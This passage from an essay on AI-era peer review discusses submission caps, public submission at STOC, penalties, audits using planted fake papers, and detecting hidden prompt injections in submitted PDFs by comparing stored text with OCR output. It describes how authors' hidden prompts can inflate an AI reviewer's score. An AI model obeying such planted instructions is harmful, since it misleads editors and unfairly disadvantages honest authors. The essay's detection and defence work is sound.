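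The talk is also where non-native speakers are most disadvantaged. STOC promises to ignore production quality, and authors can ask the chair for an exemption from any rule, but the reviewer decides what counts as a poor talk and could easily be influenced by an accent or a nervous delivery.

By mid-November STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers, about twice the usual 800 and more than the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. The papers' videos would run for 555 to 830 hours in total, or six to eight hours per committee member if one member watched each video. The conference announces its decisions on 1 February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the videos exposed any author.

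Public submission lets reviewers give a paper to an LLM without leaking confidential work, though STOC's call for papers still requires the authors' consent. It also lets anyone search the files for hidden text, which outsiders usually can't do with conference submissions.

The drawback is the loss of anonymity. Human reviewers and models both favour well-known institutions, so unknown authors are at a disadvantage when names are visible. Readers will also be able to work out which papers STOC rejected. TMLR also plans to relax anonymity to allow projects with public demonstrations.

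### Limits on submissions

Submission limits like STOC's are spreading. In October 2026 arXiv announced that submitters in every field would be limited to two submissions a month, as 남 (2026) reports in *아카이브, 논문 제출 월 2편으로 제한…AI발 저품질 논문 급증*. TMLR's submissions tripled in a year and those by single authors rose thirteenfold, according to 机器之心. Since July TMLR has let people who write alone submit two papers a year, and people who always write in groups of nine submit nine. Active reviewers may submit twice as many.

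For 2027, ICLR allows 20 papers per author, but only one for a "new author", meaning someone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. The burden falls mostly on people with no record, since a newcomer with two good papers must hold one back.

These limits save reviewers' time, which careful review requires, but they don't detect fake papers. A paper mill with hundreds of customers can submit hundreds of papers without any customer exceeding the limit. The limits also don't necessarily stop submissions from growing. STOC's organisers report that ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before, although the number might have been higher without its limits.

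### Finding hidden text

A venue can find most hidden prompts by comparing the text stored in a PDF with the text a person would see:

1. A program copies the characters straight from the file.
2. It also draws each page as an image and reads the image with OCR.
3. It lines up the two versions and lists every passage that occurs only in the first.
4. A person looks at the passages on the list.

The comparison works no matter how well the paper is written, and it is equally useful whether people or models do the reviewing. It adds almost no work for honest authors, because most false alarms, such as garbled formulas or image descriptions for blind readers, take seconds to dismiss.

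Each step has worked separately. Brown found his prompt by searching the stored text, and in Keuper's tests, OCR on an image of the page did not pick up the white sentence. There still seems to be no published trial on a whole conference's submissions. A venue that runs its own AI reviewer could more simply give the model only the page images.

This doesn't stop an instruction printed in ordinary black type in an appendix, because both versions contain it and reviewers may never look there. The venue can search for such instructions with a list of typical phrases, or ask a separate model to report any sentence addressed to an AI. These checks can't stop presentation gaming, because authors want everybody to read a flattering abstract.

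#### Rules and penalties

A search for hidden prompts needs a rule to enforce. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and says the organisers may desk-reject every paper by the same author, whether or not all the authors knew about the attempt. ICML also keeps the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences and journals on request. The steering committee of ACM MM, a multimedia conference, voted in December 2025 on a list of grounds for desk rejection that included hidden prompts.

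In September 2026, South Korea's science ministry issued an ethics guide for AI in government-funded research. Edaily's *“AI가 쓴 연구라도 책임은 연구자”…국가R&D에 AI 윤리 가이드* (2026) reports its central principle, that researchers remain responsible for the results even if AI helped produce them. This guide may be the same document as the South Korean guidelines banning hidden prompts that Retraction Watch listed that month.

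That month the South Korean cabinet also approved much heavier fines for research misconduct, which can reach 30 times the grant from March 2027 (박, 2026, *연구부정, 지원금 30배까지 물린다…평가체계도 전면 개편*). A fine that large for a hidden prompt would depend on the authorities treating it as research misconduct, as ICLR does, rather than as the lesser offence Lin suggested.

ICML's treatment of co-authors is the hardest part to defend. The reason is presumably that organisers can't find out who typed a sentence, and any author could otherwise blame a colleague. But even a co-author who reads the final PDF carefully can't see white text. A venue could make the rule much fairer by running the comparison when authors upload a paper and showing all of them the result. No author would then have an excuse, and an innocent co-author could object in time. This would also warn a cheat, but the prompt would be gone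 before any model read it.

Venues that plant their own prompts must also keep a record of them, so that they don't accuse authors of the conference's own trick.

### Acting on a warning

Finding a problem doesn't help if the paper goes through anyway, as it did with some of Bohannon's editors and with the AI reviewers in BadScientist. A blocking rule would stop the paper until a person has settled the concern and recorded how.

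ICLR already blocks papers for invented references, which a person can confirm in minutes. Vaguer suspicions are too unreliable for this. The best model tested in BadScientist wrongly flagged 45% of the real papers, so blocking every paper it flagged would hold up nearly half of a journal's honest authors.

Venues should therefore block a paper only over concerns that name something checkable, such as a missing source, a total that doesn't add up, a control group that didn't receive the solvent, or hidden text. Authors and editors should both see the concern and have deadlines for answering it, because otherwise the delay from a false alarm amounts to a rejection.

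A blocking rule can't help at a journal that wants the fee. Bohannon's worst venues would have ignored it or never adopted it.

### Models alongside people

Adding models to human reviewers helps most when their mistakes differ. The earlier formula assumed that every pair of reviewers had the same correlation, ρ. If the pairs differ, the formula for M reviewers becomes:

```
variance of the average = σ² × (M + 2 × sum of the correlations of all pairs) / M²
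```

The ICLR 2026 scores gave correlations of about 0.18 between two people, 0.49 between two models and 0.15 between a person and a model. Treating these as correlations between errors, which is only roughly right, gives:

| Reviewers | Variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.59σ² |
| Three people | 0.45σ² |
| Two people and one model | 0.44σ² |
| Two people and two models | 0.41σ² |
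| Three models | 0.66σ² |

On these figures, adding a model to two human reviewers stabilizes the average score about as much as adding a third person would, and a second model helps very little. This assumes that the venue first corrects for the model's general leniency. It may also overstate the model's value, because a low correlation with human scores may mean that the model's scores depend on something irrelevant, such as style.

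The formula covers only honest mistakes. If an author manipulates the model, the editor would do better to use the middle score than the average. Suppose two people give a paper 4 and 5, and a hidden prompt raises the model's score from 4 to 10. The average rises from 4.3 to 6.3, while the middle score rises from 4 to 5 and can't go above the higher human score.

The venues that have tried official AI reviews left scores out. TMLR's AI review also contains no recommendation, and an action editor makes the decision. STOC holds its committee members and outside reviewers responsible for every review and decision, whatever help they had.

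Having a named person make the decision is a modest safeguard with some evidence behind it. Koyama stopped the Ottoman paper because he doubted that there had been an election, and Mahoney noticed the odd charts that her tools had missed. But people named on the masthead also accepted most of the hoaxes. A name mainly gives readers somebody to question afterwards. It does little if an editor with dozens of papers just follows the model's summary, and no venue has published figures on how often that happens.

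### Hoaxes as regular audits

All of these safeguards may weaken without anyone noticing, since editors never see the fakes they miss. A venue can find out by submitting fakes to itself. The hoaxers did this without permission and only once each. Sakana's machine-written workshop papers and Skuse's manuscripts for *IEEE Access* had the organisers' consent, but were also single tests, with three papers and two. A regular programme is still only a proposal. It could work like this:

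1. The venue tells reviewers when they sign up that a few submissions each year are tests.
2. A small team takes sound papers, with their authors' agreement, and makes a copy of each with one known defect, such as a missing control, invented data or a hidden prompt.
3. The sound and the altered versions go to different reviewers through the ordinary process.
4. The team records which versions the editors accept and which reports name the defect.
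5. It withdraws all the test papers before publication, tells everyone involved, and publishes the totals.

The sound copies matter as much as the fakes, because they supply the control that Bohannon's test lacked.

A useful test needs a fair number of papers. If reviewers catch 30 out of 100 fakes, the true rate probably lies between 21% and 39%. That is precise enough to detect a new safeguard that doubles the rate, but not one that raises it by a few points. One hundred pairs would have made up under 1% of ICML's 2026 submissions and used about 650 of its roughly 80,000 reviews. At four hours each, those reviews would take 2,600 hours of unpaid work on papers that nobody will publish, from people who already say they use LLMs because of their workload.

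An AI reviewer is much easier to audit than a human one. The venue can test it on sound and altered copies of old papers, as Zubeldia and colleagues did, without using any volunteer's time, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Most venues that adopt an official AI reviewer could start with this test.

Auer objects that hidden prompts presume bad faith, and the same objection applies to planted fakes. Warning reviewers in advance and publishing only totals, so that nobody's mistake becomes public, partly answer the objection. But a warning could also make reviewers more suspicious of honest papers that look unusual, which often come from newcomers. The sound copies would reveal this only if some of them looked unusual too.

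Audits also conflict with STOC's approach. If every submission must be on arXiv under its authors' real names, a venue can't plant a fake paper without adding false research to the public record, as Diago's hoax paper about craving prime numbers did.
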